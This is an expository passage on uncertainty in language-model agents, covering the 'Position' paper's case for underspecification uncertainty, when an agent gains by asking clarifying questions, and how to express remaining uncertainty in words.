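Abstaining is often the wrong response in a conversation, because the model could instead ask the user a question or look something up. Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci argue in *Position* that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for language-model agents, systems that carry out tasks and interact with people. They give as reasons that researchers define the two terms in conflicting ways and, more importantly, that users leave things unsaid.

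A conventional classifier has one task, but a language model has to work out which task the user has in mind. Its uncertainty about the answer depends on both:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | task) × P(task | conversation)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. Suppose a user types only "kichwa", and there is a 60% chance that he wants a translation and a 40% chance that he wants the pronunciation. A model that knew both perfectly would still have 0.97 bits of uncertainty about what to reply. More training data might improve the 60:40 estimate, but couldn't reveal what this user wants. Even when the task is clear, details may be missing. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out hasn't said in which country.

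*Position* calls these "underspecification uncertainties" and proposes "interactive learning" to reduce them. Interactive learning helps an agent handle the present case, whereas active learning improves a model for future ones. The agent gets its information from a person, who may not know the answer and will lose patience if asked too much. But if the agent never asks, it must either cover every possibility at length or make assumptions without telling the user.

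The value-of-information calculation from the coin examples can help an agent decide whether to ask a question. If a right reply is worth 1 and a question subtracts 0.1 for lost patience, the agent should ask the user who typed "kichwa", because guessing the task is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9. If the chance that he wanted a translation were 95%, the agent should translate without asking. In practice, these probabilities are hard to estimate. *Position* cites a test of older models in which the best one, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 57% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In *Why Don't You Know?*, newer models almost never asked clarifying questions, which suggests that they have not solved the problem.

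One objection is that agents need no new theory because they could learn from records of past conversations, such as customer-service chats, when to ask a question. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this for standardised tasks with plenty of data, but they worry that an agent trained this way may ask a question because it usually comes next, even if the user has already answered it.

Defenders of the two-way split can point out that ambiguity fits the definition of aleatoric uncertainty, relative to the text so far. The papers from 2026 that measure ambiguity mostly take this view, and they get useful results. But, as in the earlier train example, asking can often remove this uncertainty, and the label "aleatoric" also covers situations that need different responses:

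| Question | Why the answer is uncertain | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Name one end of a horse" | Both answers are right | Give either |
| "How did the coin land?", after two tosses | The user hasn't said which coin | Ask |
| "How will this fair coin land?" | The outcome is random | Give the odds |
| "Does 'kichwa' mean head or tail?" | The model doesn't know | Look it up |
| "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" | The model counts badly | Go through the letters |

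The questions about the horse, the two tosses and the fair coin are all aleatoric given their text, but only one calls for asking the user. "Kichwa" and the letter count are both epistemic, but a dictionary helps only with "Kichwa". An agent therefore needs to know how much each available action would reduce its uncertainty, which is close to what Bickford-Smith and colleagues recommend for prediction in general. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty remains useful during training, and *Position* itself accepts that it matters when choosing which examples to label.

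*Position* also recommends that agents explain their remaining uncertainty in words, including which answers are possible, why the agent can't choose between them and what would settle it. People may trust a high confidence score blindly, although a number is better when another program has to compare it with a threshold. Words can mislead too. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, distinguishes a model's internal uncertainty from the uncertainty it expresses, and does the same for people. It warns that readers take a model's "probably" as a sign of belief, even though training on human preferences has shaped the model's choice of words.

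One way to check such explanations is to sample direct answers repeatedly. If a model writes that "kichwa" could mean head or tail, but every sampled answer is "tail", the explanation doesn't match the model's probabilities.
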